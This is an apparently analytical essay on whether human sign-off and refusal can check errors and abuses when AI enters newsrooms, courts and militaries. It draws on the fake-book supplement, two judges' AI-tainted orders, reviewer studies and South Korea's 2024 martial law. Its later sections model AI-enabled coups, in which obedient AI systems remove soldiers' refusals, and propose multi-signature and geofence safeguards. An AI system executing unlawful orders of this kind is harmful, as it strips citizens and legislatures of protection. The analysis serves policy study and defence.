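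An editor could have checked the book list in a few minutes. It is much harder to notice that a story leaves out a court ruling, because nothing on the page looks wrong and people tend to accept a machine's output too easily.

Approval can block an action but can't make one happen, a limit that also matters more to newspapers than to courts or armies. A judge who refuses to extend a detention protects the prisoner, and so does an officer who refuses to carry it out. An editor can keep a false story out of the paper, but one who refuses to run a true story about the detention may be doing what the minister wants, and only another paper can then print it.

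### Rivals and sources

A book blogger spotted the false titles four days after they were printed in Philadelphia. She posted a picture of the list on the evening of 19 May, the day after it appeared in Chicago. 404 Media published its story at 10:46 the next morning, before the Sun-Times had answered its questions. The Atlantic then found invented quotations and experts elsewhere in the supplement, according to eWeek. Kennedy (2025), in *That AI-generated list of fake books was published by a Hearst subsidiary*, notes that the Sun-Times got most of the attention, even though the Inquirer had printed the list first.

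The blogger knew books, and the reporters who followed her stood to gain a story. A model has no such reason to look for another model's mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found that it tends to accept the ones it would have made itself. Competition between papers doesn't guarantee that errors are caught either, since no rival paper seems to have noticed the list before the blogger did. If reporters investigating a rival's story all consult the model that produced the error, they may conclude there is nothing to report.

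A newspaper also depends on people who bring it documents. A prison clerk who wants to leak the injured strike leader's custody record can choose a reporter whose past work she trusts, and go to another if the first one's editor seems too friendly with the ministry. She might trust reporters partly because some have gone to jail to protect their sources.

AI tools can undermine that choice without her knowing. The Center for Journalism Ethics' *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?* (2026) warns that a reporter who uses an outside AI service to transcribe an interview with a government whistleblower could expose the source's identity. If competing papers use the same service, a ministry that gets access to its records can search for the clerk no matter which reporter she chose. Papers can prevent this by keeping such interviews off outside services, but only if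 reporters know about the danger. The same article describes a reporter at the Wisconsin State Journal who had an AI program on her work computer but no training or written policy.

### Would rivals still choose different stories?

AI can make newspapers more alike in which events they cover and how they describe them. The choice of events matters more for checks on power, because a story that nobody covers cannot be corrected.

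Suppose 500 documents arrive in a week and each of five papers has time to read 20 of them. If each paper picked at random, a given document would have a

1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.18

chance that at least one paper read it, so the five together would read about 92 different documents. If all five let the same model rank the documents with the same instructions, and each read the top 20, they would read only 20 between them. Editors do not choose at random, and they already follow one another, so the real loss would be smaller.

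Experiments that give models an editor's job usually test how well they do it. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) had several models rate 30 articles from European public broadcasters and compared the ratings with those of human experts. Close agreement would be useful to a broadcaster that wants help with sorting, but a model that reproduces the taste of an average panel would steer competing outlets towards the same articles. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) asked models to act as an experienced editor and pick one of three articles on the same topic from different outlets. It concluded that models have hidden preferences among sources, which affect their output. Rival newspapers using the same model could therefore end up favouring the same sources.

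The best evidence on sameness concerns how news outlets describe the same event. In *Imitating AI agents increase diversity in homogeneous information environments*, Johansen and Baumann (2025) started with all 104,761 news articles that Danish outlets published online in 2022. They replaced between 10% and 50% of them with versions a model wrote by imitating one or two other articles on the same event. They compared articles using a program that scores two texts closer to 1 the more similar they are in meaning. They ran the simulation with three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta.

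The original articles were already fairly similar, with an average similarity score of 0.79. The average fell to 0.70 when Johansen and Baumann left out articles that relied on Denmark's national news agency, a powerful supplier that newspapers shared long before they had AI.

In the full set of articles, the AI versions made coverage more varied. The articles without agency material were more varied to begin with, and there the AI versions made coverage more alike when the model imitated a single article, but not when it combined two. The added variety was mostly in style. The AI versions left out names and numbers from the originals far more often than they added new ones, so readers got fewer facts.

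This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the instructions told the model to write something substantially different from the article it was imitating, in the style of a particular outlet, whereas a hurried editor might ask only for a rewrite. An older experiment, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), found that people's essays were more alike when they wrote with the help of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, than when they wrote alone. The essays were on set topics, not news.

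American newspapers do not yet use AI evenly enough to sound alike. Russell and colleagues ran the detector on 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and found AI text in about 9% of them. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was above 15% at two chains and under 1% at papers owned by Hearst, the parent company of King Features. About 5% of articles on crime and justice contained AI text, a lower share than for most topics. The risk is therefore greatest in small towns, where a paper may have no rival to correct it.

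Nobody appears to have measured whether competing newspapers that use the same model still choose different stories. A detector cannot show this, because it examines what papers print and not the leads that a model ranked too low for anyone to read. Two rival papers could find out by giving one model the documents that both received in a past month and comparing its choices with the stories each paper ran. Stories that only one paper ran and the model ranked low would be at risk of being missed.

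## The judges who signed AI-written orders

In the same summer that two newspapers printed the supplement no newsroom editor had read, two US federal judges issued orders with serious errors that they later traced to AI tools. A court order should be safer than a newspaper supplement because a judge answers for every line, and both judges also had staff who were supposed to check every draft in several stages.

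Sign-off is probably the easiest safeguard for an institution to adopt, but it protects against a shared mistake only if the signer would notice it.

### Two orders withdrawn on the same day

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey was hearing a securities lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. On 30 June 2025 his court published an opinion that attributed inaccurate quotations to the defendants and quoted sentences that did not appear in the decisions it cited. It also said that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had actually dismissed, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

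Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi for almost 40 years, was hearing a challenge to a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July he issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law while the court considers it. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case, quoted four phrases that the law does not contain, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record (Arrington 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

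Defence lawyers pointed out the errors in both orders on 22 July, and both judges withdrew their orders the next day. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the judges in October to ask what part AI had played. Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) replied through the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law school intern, against the rules of the judge and the school | A law clerk |
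| Which tool | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, to help with a first draft |
| Which step the draft skipped | The whole review, including citation checks | The whole review, including citation checks |
| Who caught the errors | Defence lawyers | Lawyers for the state, which was defending its law |
| What the judge changed | Put his ban on AI in writing and tightened the review | Had a second clerk review every draft, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases |

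The two courts used different AI products and got the same kind of failure within three weeks. Buying from different vendors would not have helped, because in both chambers the fault lay in how a draft became an order. (Perplexity, an AI search service, can also run on other companies' models, so the tools may have been less different than their names.)

Both judges blamed the release of an early draft that nobody had reviewed. This is plausible, but their letters are dated a day apart, went to the same office and share several sentences almost word for word, so they are weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be. Neither judge explained how an order could go out in his name before review, or said whether he had read it.

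### A correction that kept a nonexistent case

Wingate's replacement order is more troubling than the original because he must have known that something had gone wrong when he issued it. It still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. The newspaper Mississippi Today reported this within a week, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) noted. Whoever corrected the order seems to have removed the errors the state's lawyers had listed and trusted the rest.

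On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, threw out Wingate's later injunction against the law and ordered the case reassigned to another judge (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). Wingate had called the errors clerical and told Grassley that they did not affect his core reasoning. The appeals court objected that he had removed the false facts without explaining why the order could stand without them (quoted in The National Law Review, 2026, *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL*). The court also thought he would have trouble setting aside views he had formed on false findings.

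The opinion is unusually harsh, and some of its criticism concerns Wingate's reading of the law, not the AI. One of the three judges joined only its final paragraph. But the court's worry about first impressions is reasonable, because removing a draft's false support may not change the mind of someone the draft has already persuaded.

An Oklahoma state judge admitted that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist, after he used ChatGPT for research, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). Because the judge both used the tool and reviewed the order, his signature did not mean that a second person had checked it.

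In the two federal cases, the people who found the errors had reasons to look. The defence lawyers wanted to win, the newspaper wanted a story and the senator wanted to show that he was overseeing the courts. They also needed to see the documents. The Fifth Circuit wrote that it was lucky to have the original order. Wingate had removed it from public view, and it was in the file only because the state's lawyers had put a copy back. Many courts can't count on people like these to check their orders. At a Stanford conference, panellists said that state judges may handle more than 100 cases in a morning and that three-quarters of litigants have no lawyer (Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*). If one of the detained strike leaders had no lawyer, a false citation in his detention order could easily have gone unnoticed.

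### Bans, printouts and guidance

Eight days after the judges withdrew their orders, the judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all federal courts. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that the guidance warns against delegating decisions to AI, recommends that users independently verify all AI output, and reminds them that they remain accountable for the work. These are sensible rules, but both judges already had review procedures at least as demanding. Overley (2026) reports in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that by November 2026 officials were close to shelving plans for binding rules.

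Neals's remedy, a written ban, looks weaker than Wingate's. The intern had already ignored a spoken ban and a school policy, and a written one may make the next intern hide AI use more carefully. Neals also acknowledged that ordinary research tools now contain AI that users cannot avoid. Other judges and law professors thought he should embrace AI instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

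Wingate's practice of attaching printed copies of cited cases would have exposed the error in the Norfolk case, because nobody can print a judgment that doesn't exist. It would not help the judge in the detention scene. Her draft would cite the emergency law and several real cases, and her clerk would attach them all, but the later ruling would be missing because the draft didn't cite it.

### What reviewers miss

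Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, had described the underlying problem three years earlier in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot provide the required oversight. He thought such policies could even do harm, since an agency can adopt a faulty system and feel safe because it can point to the person in charge. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before relying on it.

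Much of the evidence available to Green came from systems that give a score or recommendation, such as an estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend. A language model also writes the reasons, with quotations and citations, so its mistakes look like finished legal work. Later experiments have measured how people handle this kind of help, and their results are more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests.

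The experiment closest to court work is *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A court can give a default judgment when the person being sued never responds. Nobody argues the other side, so the court has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Researchers built an assistant that points out defects in a case file and supports each finding with quotations and tables from the original documents. In a test with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than those who did not. On requirements that involved a long search through documents, the assistant reduced errors by up to 53%.

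So people can do better with AI than without it, at least when they can compare its findings with the file. The students had more time and resources than court staff, so the researchers consider the test conservative. That is fair for speed and searching, but hurried staff would also be less likely to open the file and check a quotation.

An average gain does not show how people behave when the AI is wrong, which is when a check on mistakes has to work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, where the key question was whether the share was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts dropped their first answer for the AI's opposite one 67 times, correcting a mistake 29 times and giving up a correct answer 38 times.

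Those 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 assessments. That figure understates how often the experts gave in to bad advice, because the 560 include every assessment in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert. Time pressure did not make the experts give in more often, but it made their estimates worse when they did.

A trial of AI assistance for lung pathology was more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared pathologists' assessments with and without the model, and found that their accuracy fell after AI help in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. One reason is that the model was wrong just 120 times. In 12 observations, the researchers classed the harm as the adoption of a wrong AI answer, which is one for every ten wrong answers. But people in a trial know that someone is measuring their accuracy. Outside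 a trial, a pathologist who has seen 43 correct answers for every wrong one may well stop checking.

Doctors working with a general language model also do not reliably beat the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials. In one, giving doctors access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but the combination still wasn't clearly better than the AI alone. In another experiment, clinicians' accuracy fell when they were given systematically biased AI recommendations, and adding visual explanations did not solve the problem.

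The experiments tested medical images and diagnoses, and a missing precedent in a legal order may be harder to notice than a misjudged tissue sample. Together, they still suggest that Green was too pessimistic about whether reviewers can add anything, but right that nobody should assume they do.

### Five reviewers and one draft

Suppose that 5% of an AI tool's draft orders contain a serious error. A reviewer who catches 80% of these errors lets through

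0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01,

or 1% of all orders. A reviewer who catches only 20% lets through

0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04,

or 4%. From outside, it is hard to tell which reviewer a court has. If neither ever rejects a good draft, the careful one signs 96% of drafts and the careless one 99%.

Adding reviewers helps less when they all miss the same errors. In Wingate's chambers, a second clerk now reads each draft before the judge does. If the reviewers err independently, each one catches some of the errors the others missed. But suppose they all trust the draft and catch only the obvious fifth of its errors, such as a party's name that does not match the file. The first reviewer then removes those errors, and the others find nothing more to correct.

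| Reviewers | Each catches 80%, independently | Each catches 20%, independently | Each catches the same 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 2.6% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 1.6% | 4% |

The figures are the share of orders that go out with a serious error. Real reviewers fall between the last two columns, because people who defer to a draft still notice slightly different things. They may also do worse together than each would alone. A clerk who knows that another clerk and a judge will read the draft has less reason to look up a citation, and the judge may assume the clerks have done it.

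Software used to review a draft can also let its errors through. Neals and Wingate both noted in footnotes that their citation checker's vendor had built AI into it, but said that clerks verify its work. Such a checker might make the same mistakes as the drafting tool, so a plain search of a register of judgments would be a safer way to check whether a case exists.

### When a signature adds judgement

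A reviewer contributes most when she forms her own view before seeing the AI's. In experiments, people given wrong algorithmic advice made worse judgements, particularly when they saw it before deciding for themselves. Reviewers who decide first can still be misled, as were the experts who abandoned 38 correct answers, but they know when they are changing their minds.

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling, but only after he has decided the case and in areas of law he knows well, according to Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. However, he usually starts preparing for a hearing with an AI-written timeline of the case, and he may ask the AI to identify weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. He says he also does his own preparation. A judge who skipped her own preparation would form her first view of the case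 from the AI's account of the facts, so the AI would have influenced her decision even if she made it before the AI drafted the ruling.

She also needs time and the original documents. A judge with 100 cases in a morning can't review the orders she signs. The model's explanation is a poor substitute for the file because it can make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which explanations made doctors agree more often with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. Some of the documents must come from somewhere other than the model, or a gap like the missing ruling in the detention scene will stay hidden.

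Reviewers should be able to reject a draft without suffering for it. A US federal judge has a job for life, so she can safely reject any draft. But clerks and interns do most of the checking, and their careers depend on her good opinion. A clerk who rejects a draft on a Friday afternoon may also have to write a new one by Monday. Harsh rules can make checking harder by discouraging staff from disclosing AI use. Neals's intern never disclosed using ChatGPT, so a reviewer would not have known to distrust the opinion's quotations. Courts could let staff admit to AI use without punishment and punish them only for hiding it. The judge should bear the penalty for signing carelessly. In March 2026 a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge who had not checked citations that the parties had submitted.

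The last condition is that reviewers keep the skills they need to check the AI's work. Rodriguez says a chronology would take his clerks up to an hour and the AI produces one instantly. He can judge the result because he has read such files for more than 20 years. A clerk who has never built a chronology will find it harder to notice that one omits the day the prisoner was injured. A court could have clerks prepare every tenth case without AI, to keep them in practice and to provide a comparison for the AI's work.

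A court can measure whether its reviewers meet these conditions. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI, and examined how far the experts corrected it. A court could similarly plant errors in AI drafts and count how many its staff catch, which would be the sort of evidence Green wanted. It should use closed cases, because a draft with planted errors could be filed by mistake in an open one.

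### If the AI is better than the judge

Human judges are not a very high standard to compare AI with. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, lists studies in which judges stuck to the first number they heard, favoured evidence for what they already believed or treated members of their own group better. In asylum cases, the outcome depends heavily on which judge a person gets, even though courts assign the judges at random. Meanwhile, Posner and Saran found that OpenAI's GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and was less swayed than real judges by sympathy for a defendant, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*

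Many courts also have too few people to work carefully. Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 residents, compared with 22 in the European Union (The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*). To test whether AI could help, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani judges into three groups. One got an AI assistant and training in how to use it, another got the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training. Judges trained to use the assistant were more likely to adopt it. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports a productivity gain of 6.3%. A faster court helps people who have waited years for a hearing, but we can infer little from a gain in speed about how many of the AI's errors the judges caught.

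So suppose that the AI really is better. On some yes-or-no question a judge working alone is wrong 10% of the time and the AI 5%, and their errors are independent. If the judge signs whatever the AI drafts, the error rate halves, which is good for most of the people in front of her. She could also decide first and then compare. They would both be wrong in

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005,

or 0.5% of cases, and they would disagree in

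0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14,

or 14%. Everything depends on what she does with that 14%. If a second look at the documents leads her to the right answer in 80% of the disagreements, the total error rate is 0.5% + 2.8% = 3.3%, better than the AI alone. If she picks at random, it is 7.5%, which is worse.

The AI is right in about 68% of the disagreements, so a judge has to settle more than about 68% of them correctly to do better than always deferring. This may partly explain why doctors using AI so often fail to beat the AI alone. Deferring is also not simply laziness, because a judge with no time for a second look makes fewer mistakes if she defers.

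If a judge defers to the AI, her signature is no longer a check. When the police use the same model to decide whether a detention is lawful, a prisoner who asks that judge for release gets no independent review. This hardly matters in an undisputed claim for an unpaid bill, where speed and average accuracy count for most, but it matters a great deal when the state is holding someone and the court is there to test the state's reasons. Courts could accept light review of AI drafts in undisputed claims, but require judges in detention cases to write down their decision and its grounds before they open the AI's.

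## The soldiers and legislators who stopped martial law in South Korea

Sign-off protects against mistakes in a draft, but it helps much less when the person giving an order fully understands and intends its effects. People are then protected only if someone who has to carry out the order refuses. Many people in South Korea were in a position to refuse on the night of 3 to 4 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol sent soldiers and police to stop parliament from voting against him. Courts, legislators and reporters have since spent two years establishing who gave which order and who obeyed it.

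### A race against a vote

The opposition controlled the National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, and had cut Yoon's budget and moved to impeach his officials. At 22:27 he declared martial law on television. A decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control. The constitution lets the Assembly end martial law by a majority vote of its 300 members, so to block that vote Yoon's forces had to keep at least 150 of them out of the chamber.

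The cabinet should have been the first obstacle, since the law requires it to discuss martial law beforehand. Yoon instead told some ministers what he had decided and called others too late or not at all. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for this and other offences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

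According to the Constitutional Court verdict that removed Yoon from office in April 2025, translated in *Special Note*, he then telephoned the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, six times, and Cho ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly. Some members climbed over the wall and others never got in. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) reports that thousands of citizens started marching towards the building within minutes of the broadcast, and that some of them helped members past the police.

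Special forces were supposed to arrive by helicopter but needed permission to fly over Seoul. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flights were for. The defence ministry later put the delay at 42 minutes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of National Defense to Commend 11 Service Members*. Soldiers broke through the windows of the main building at about 00:36, which was 26 minutes before the vote. Without the delay, they might have broken in more than an hour before it.

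Inside the National Assembly, staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon told the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-geun, and others to break down the doors and drag everyone out. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had denied that the order concerned lawmakers.

At 01:02, the 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to lift martial law. Soldiers began to leave nine minutes later, but Yoon did not accept the vote until 04:26. An officer who overheard his calls testified that Yoon wanted the troops to keep trying to get in even if the vote passed, and that Yoon said he could declare martial law two or three more times, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial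 law declaration*.

### Refusals, delays and half-measures

Some of the refusals were clear. All seven members of the legal office at the Defense Counterintelligence Command, a military security agency, objected to its orders to seize the election commission's servers. One army corps stayed in its barracks after its legal director said the orders were illegal, although other corps sent troops. Yoon personally called Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, and asked him to help arrest politicians, but Hong ignored the request.

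Others just went slowly. The Korea Times (2024) reported that one counterintelligence officer turned back at a motorway rest stop, and that an opposition lawmaker credited the soldiers' passive resistance with keeping the servers in the building. The Constitutional Court also thought that slow obedience by soldiers and police, along with citizens' resistance, had allowed the Assembly to vote quickly.

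Many people obeyed one order and resisted another. The police chief sealed off the Assembly but did not help arrest its members or locate the people on a list he had been given. His lawyers argued that someone without legal training could not have known within hours that martial law was obviously unconstitutional, when the Constitutional Court had needed months, according to The Asia Business Daily. A court sentenced the police chief to 12 years in prison (Koo, *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*). Kwak claimed to have defied the order to remove the lawmakers, but one of his brigade commanders testified that Kwak had passed it on to him (The Asia Business Daily, *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*).

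Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's case is the hardest to judge. He had orders to help bring out the lawmakers, but told his troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly. In September 2025 the defence ministry chose him for a medal. In August 2026 a special prosecutor charged him with taking part in the insurrection, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. The prosecutor's team says he sent the troops towards the Assembly knowing there was no terrorist attack, and it has evidence that he told them to leave their guns in the vehicles and take batons (Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops*). He may have given that order to prepare for dragging people out or to avoid bloodshed. His lawyers say he took the operation for an unannounced drill and kept the troops waiting on purpose. An earlier special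 prosecutor had decided not to charge him.

In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judges treated his decision to send troops to the parliament as the heart of the case (The Dong-Ilbo, *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection*, 2026). Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and an appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026).

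### The same night with AI

In 2024, each order in the table needed people to carry it out. A president could give the same orders in a country where AI systems do the military's planning, surveillance and communications, and drones and robots supply some of the force.

| What the president needs | Who provided it or refused in 2024 | What happens with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to fly over the capital | A colonel, who refused three times | Software may reject a request without a stated purpose, but a senior officer can override it in seconds |
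| The whereabouts of 14 politicians and others | The police chief and the deputy intelligence chief, who did not help | Cameras and phone records locate them in minutes |
| A legal basis for seizing election servers | Seven military lawyers, who objected | A model drafts one, unless its rules forbid it |
| Orders passed down to the troops | Generals and colonels, some of whom delayed or softened them | Orders go directly to each unit |
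| A sealed parliament | Police, who did not stop everyone climbing the wall | Drones spot every climber, and officers or robots hold them |
| An empty chamber | Soldiers, who mostly avoided violence | Robots can break the doors, and some soldiers may still refuse to follow |
| Troops that stay after the vote | Soldiers, who started leaving at 01:11 | Machines wait for the president's order |

Most of the refusals before the vote would not happen. The members of parliament, their staff and the citizens outside would still resist, but they might not have as much time as they did in 2024. The Assembly's speaker, who climbed a fence to open the session, was one of the 14 people the counterintelligence commander wanted to find.

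Slow obedience would almost completely disappear if AI systems carried out the orders. An officer who stops at a rest area has not refused an order, so his commander may not replace him until it is too late. An AI system usually either carries out an instruction or declines it, and a commander would know at once if it declined.

The machines would also have been more dangerous than the soldiers after the vote. In 1952 a South Korean president ignored the Assembly's vote to lift martial law, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*. In 2024 the soldiers were already leaving more than three hours before Yoon gave in. Machines that obeyed only him would have stayed in the building, and the vote would have had much less effect.

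Even the soldiers who remained might find it harder to refuse, because they would know less. In 2024, commanders told many soldiers very little, and some soldiers learned of martial law from the news. A soldier who asks the army's AI assistant whether his orders are lawful would get an answer from a system his commanders control. If journalists use the same model, the news may not help him either.

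### Twenty officers or three signatures

Suppose an unlawful operation needs 20 officers, each of whom refuses independently with probability 0.05. The chance that nobody refuses is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Now suppose AI does most of the work, and only three people have to sign off. The chance that nobody refuses is

0.95³ ≈ 0.86.

So refusals stop the operation 64% of the time with 20 officers and 14% of the time with three, if one refusal is enough.

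One refusal often isn't enough, because a leader can replace people who refuse. Suppose he has time to replace two of them with others who obey, so it takes at least three refusals to stop him. The 20 officers would then stop the operation 7.5% of the time. Three signatories would stop it only if all of them refused, which would happen about once in 8,000 attempts.

An officer who sees a colleague refuse is also more likely to refuse. Tom Davidson, co-author of the report on AI-enabled coups, gives one reason in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince every unit that the others have already joined.

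Suppose that once one officer has refused, each officer who gets an order after that has a 25% chance of refusing.

| Assumption | Chance that 20 officers stop the operation | Chance that 3 signatories stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal is enough | 64% | 14% |
| It takes three refusals | 7.5% | 0.01% |
| It takes three refusals, and refusals spread | 45% | 0.3% |

When refusal spreads from one person to another, it restores much of the protection lost by replacing people, but only if enough people remain for it to spread to. Obedience can spread too. If the first ten officers obey, the eleventh may conclude that everyone has agreed.

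A leader can also choose the signatories. Prosecutors allege that the counterintelligence command screened generals before martial law and blocked promotions for those who opposed it, according to Financial News (2026). Suppose one refusal is enough to stop a president's order, and each ordinary officer has an independent 5% chance of refusing. Three ordinary signatories would stop the order 14% of the time, but three loyalists with a 1% chance each would stop it only 3% of the time. If the order also needs 17 ordinary officers, choosing loyalists as the signatories lowers the chance of a refusal only from 64% to 59%.

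Replacing the officers with 20 copies of one AI model would give much less protection than 20 independent checks. If the model refuses 5% of such orders and its copies always agree, the operation fails 5% of the time.

Davidson also argues that refusal may not be enough to stop a plotter, who might need only 10% of a country's forces to be loyal if the other 90% do nothing during the crisis. Passive soldiers were enough in South Korea because the Assembly could act by itself and did so within three hours. An AI system that does nothing when unsure would help only if someone else could use the delay to act.

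### A rule the Pentagon can withdraw

In the United States, the main rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Forethought points out that the directive could be rescinded at any time, and that no specific rules cover the military's general-purpose AI systems. The department also pressed Anthropic to drop its contractual ban on using Claude for autonomous killing. Davidson thinks current law might even allow the military to program its robots to obey any order from the head of state.

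Congress could put limits in a statute, which a president could not withdraw alone. Forethought suggests using the annual defence bill, because Congress has to pass it and adding a provision is easier than passing a separate law. Its ideas include requiring several people to authorise an action, capping the autonomous force one person can command, and building weapons that do not work in certain places (geofencing).

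Requiring several people to authorise an action gives little protection if they all owe their jobs to the president. The Korean case suggests that one of them could be an officer outside the requesting unit, as Kim Moon-sang was. Another could be a judge, and the law could forbid replacing any of them during an emergency.

Capping the machine force one person can command would bring back the large number of people that makes refusal effective. About 1,580 troops took part in the Korean operation. If nobody could command machines doing the work of more than 50 soldiers, a similar operation would need 32 commanders. If each had the same 5% chance of refusing, the chance that none refused would be only 19%. The cap would have to cover orders passed down through subordinates, or one general could still direct all 32.

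A geofence controlled by parliament would protect the parliament building, the place that mattered most that night. But members could still be arrested at home, so a law would also have to require a judge's warrant before any system tracked a politician, judge or journalist.

The law should allow only people on the scene to decide to use force against a crowd or detain someone. It should also require military machines inside the country to withdraw when the legislature votes to end an emergency, whether or not the president agrees. Engineers would have to build this requirement into the machines and let the legislature test it, because a president who ignores the vote could also ignore the law.

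People also need to know that they can refuse safely. In November 2025 the South Korean government announced plans to end officials' duty to follow improper orders (Hwang 2025, *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse*). By June 2026 the defence ministry was considering rules that would let soldiers object to orders of doubtful legality and sometimes refuse them (Hwang 2026, *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*). Such rules should specify what an officer in Colonel Cho's position must do. Otherwise the next officer in that position may conclude that obeying is safer than quietly keeping his troops at a bridge.

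### Speed, rivals and obedient people

Some military decisions must be made too quickly to collect several signatures. A system that shoots down incoming missiles may have only seconds to act. A law could exempt such systems from the signature requirement but not machines used against a country's own people. The plotters in Seoul, by contrast, were in a hurry only because parliament was about to vote.

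A country that puts limits on its military AI may also fall behind rivals that don't. Forethought takes this risk seriously and prefers safeguards that only slightly reduce military capability. Limits on domestic use should reduce it the least, although in South Korea the units that guard the capital would also defend it in a war.

An exception for foreign threats would be dangerous if the president alone could declare one. Yoon was convicted of ordering drones into Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). On the night he declared martial law, special forces preparing to deploy heard that the situation with North Korea was serious.

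The most difficult objection is that people often obey unlawful orders. Police closed the gates of the National Assembly, and soldiers broke its windows. In January 2025, about 200 presidential guards and other personnel stopped investigators from arresting Yoon at his home. An AI trained to follow the law might do better than many of these people, but whoever controls its training could change every copy at once, whereas Yoon had to telephone his commanders one by one.

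A law could require both a person and a law-following system to agree before force is used inside the country. Suppose the system refuses an unlawful operation 80% of the time, the 20 officers behave as in the first calculation, and any refusal is enough. The operation then fails

1 − 0.2 × 0.36 ≈ 0.93,

or 93% of the time. If someone has tampered with the system so that it always agrees, the officers still stop the operation 64% of the time. With only three signatories, that falls to 14%.
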